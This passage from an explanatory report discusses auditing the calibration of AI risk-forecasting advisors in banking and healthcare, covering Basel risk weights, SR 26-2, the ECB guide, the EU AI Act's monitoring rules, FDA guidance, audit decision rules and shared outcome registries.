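Risk-weighted exposure means the same as risk-weighted assets. The limits apply to both increases and decreases. The next table applies the Basel formula for company loans to a portfolio of loans with a maturity of two and a half years, where every borrower has a stated default probability of 1%.

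| True default rate | Change in risk-weighted exposure | Level, by size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −25% | severe |
| 1.1% | +3% | minor |
| 1.3% | +9% | major |
| 1.5% | +14% | severe |
| 2.0% | +24% | severe |

Doubling the default rate raises the exposure by only about a quarter, yet errors become severe at a true default rate of about 1.33%. An audit of 1,000 loans reliably detects only rates of 1.9% or more, so it will often miss a severe deficiency.

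The scale has no level for inconclusive data. If 13 of 1,000 borrowers default, the interval of 0.7% to 2.2% corresponds to a change of −13% to +28%, which covers all four levels. The auditor should report that range beside the grade.

Other auditors can build a similar scale from consequences that matter to them. A clinic could count the patients who fall on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. By that measure, the two British heart risk models differed by 96 men in every 1,000.

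### What bank supervisors expect

SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It keeps outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened, as part of validation. It also calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed.

The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

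A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing fast, and leaves banks to rely on their own risk management for them. The guidance therefore covers a conventional scoring model that gives a borrower a 1% chance of default, but not a language model that makes the same forecast. An auditor has no good reason to treat the two forecasts differently. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

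The ECB's guide, which explains how the ECB interprets binding EU rules, goes further on both frequency and independence. It calls for banks to validate every internal model before first use and every year after that. The people who validate a model must be separate from those who develop it. Large and complex banks should use the strongest form of separation, in which the two units report to different senior managers.

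Under the guide's section on machine learning, which predates the June 2026 release, banks should justify a model's complexity, consider validating such models more often, and test them on data from outside the training sample and from later periods. The guide also warns that if a bank trains a machine-learning model to rank borrowers and then uses the same loans to set default probabilities, those probabilities can be too low for apparently safe borrowers and too high for risky ones. On new loans, that error would appear as a calibration slope below 1.

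But the guide applies only to models that banks use to calculate capital, so it might not cover a language model that just helps officers decide which loans to review.

### Monitoring rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, will require monitoring well beyond banking. Under the amended Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, "may" provide such data. A provider could therefore be required to monitor calibration without having the outcome data to do so. Banks that already have to monitor their models under financial law can build the new duties into their existing systems.

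The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed, but its purpose is to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so it probably has little practical effect until they apply.

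The amendment also dropped a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

The Act will not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption fits poorly with how calibration fails, because a heart risk score can start to overstate risk without any design change when the population's risk falls. The exemption may also discourage repairs. Shifting an intercept might not count as a significant change, but rebuilding the model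 probably would, and the provider would then have to meet the full requirements.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical AI systems as medical devices. Its nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes updates in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows such a plan needs no new submission if the device remains safe and effective. Before seeing any outcomes, a developer could use a plan to commit to a recalibration rule that specifies the minimum number of events and the test that the new version must pass.

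The FDA's broader policy on monitoring is still unfinished. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices, including monitoring after launch. MedTech Dive later reported that an official still described the final version as planned, and an FDA agenda put it on the agency's lower-priority B-list. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

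The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in August that asked for views on monitoring after launch, among other topics. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from these rules if it meets a set of criteria that keep it from legally being a device (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*). The FDA revised its reading of those criteria in 2026. Under the 2022 version, only software that offered a list of options could qualify, and Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, call the new treatment of single recommendations the most consequential change. A hospital should therefore find out whether its risk score is a device before assuming that anyone outside is monitoring it.

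### Who holds the data, and who may prefer not to look

The organisation with the most forecasts often lacks the outcomes, and the one with the outcomes often has too few.

| | What it has | What it lacks | Why it may not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Forecasts for many clients | Outcomes, unless clients send them | Finding an error could cost it sales |
| Single bank or hospital | Outcomes and case files | Enough events | Finding an error creates work and possibly liability |
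| Supervisor | Power to require the same figures from everyone | Detailed knowledge of each case | Limited staff and many models |

Fifty banks that each make 1,000 loans with a stated 1% annual chance of default would together expect 500 defaults a year. If defaults were independent, a supervisor could use the banks' combined record to reliably detect a true rate of about 1.1%, compared with 1.9% using one bank's record. A recession would make the combined record weaker evidence, but the supervisor could still compare the banks with one another, as the EBA did in its pooled backtest. The ECB requires a common set of tests partly so that it can compare models and banks.

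A bank that buys an AI advisor may never see the code or the training data. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand the product's design and performance, and compare its forecasts with outcomes. A buyer can protect itself with a contract that guarantees access to old versions, notice of changes and the right to publish audit results.

The decision rule also affects how much evidence a vendor wants the audit to collect. If an advisor passes unless the audit finds a significant understatement of risk, a vendor with a bad product does best with a small audit. If the advisor passes only when the whole interval lies below 2%, a vendor with a good product has a reason to collect more outcomes.

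| Loans in the audit | Chance that an advisor with a true rate of 2% passes the lenient rule | Chance that a calibrated advisor passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 70% |

The strict rule keeps some good advisors out of use while outcomes accumulate. That delay is reasonable where errors are irreversible and a sound alternative exists, but it is harder to defend for a low-stakes decision such as the bank's loan review.

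An auditor's independence matters most when the data can't show whether the advisor is well calibrated, because what readers believe then depends on how the report is worded. An auditor who depends on the vendor for the next contract has a reason to write "no miscalibration found". The bank can reduce that pressure by having someone other than the vendor appoint the auditor, and by specifying in the audit plan how each possible verdict will be worded.

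### Shared outcome registries

A shared registry would collect forecasts and outcomes from many sites that use the same advisor. Regulators have taken steps in this direction. EU law already lets banks estimate risk from data pooled across institutions, under certain conditions. Yesil (December 2026) reported in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA had commissioned a surveillance system for AI devices. More than 1,600 authorised devices were available, and regulators had no central way to track their performance after launch.

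The strongest argument for a registry is that it pools events from many sites. Each site could also use it to judge how far to trust its own record. If a registry of hospitals shows that true observed-to-expected ratios vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 1, then k in the formula for partial correction is 1/0.2², or 25. A hospital that expected 10 events and had 16 would multiply its forecasts by (16 + 25)/(10 + 25), or about 1.17, instead of 1.6.

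Differences between sites can also make a pooled result misleading. If the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5 at half of the hospitals and 1.5 at the other half, and the two halves have the same number of expected events, the pooled ratio is exactly 1 even though the advisor is miscalibrated at every hospital. The registry should therefore publish the spread between sites as well as the average.

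Some of that spread may come from how sites record outcomes, as the dispute over sepsis definitions showed. When banks rely on human judgment to label defaults, the ECB asks them to check regularly for systematic differences between labellers. A registry could do this by sending the same sample of case files to several sites.

Privacy is a smaller obstacle for a calibration check than for most medical research, because the registry doesn't need patient records. For each combination of advisor version, patient group and band of stated risk, a site can send just the number of cases, the sum of their stated probabilities and the number of events. Even these totals can identify someone if a small hospital reports one death. Combining totals from several quarters or neighbouring hospitals until the count is large enough is better than the usual remedy of hiding counts below five, which would remove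 much of the evidence about rare events. But if sites send only totals, nobody can later test a group that the registry did not define at the start.

Most of the cost is in finding out what happened to people after they leave a hospital or repay a loan. Small sites may need help paying for this, and a voluntary registry could lose them first. It could also lose sites with bad results. If sites register each forecast when the advisor makes it, the registry will at least show which outcomes are missing and which sites failed to send them.
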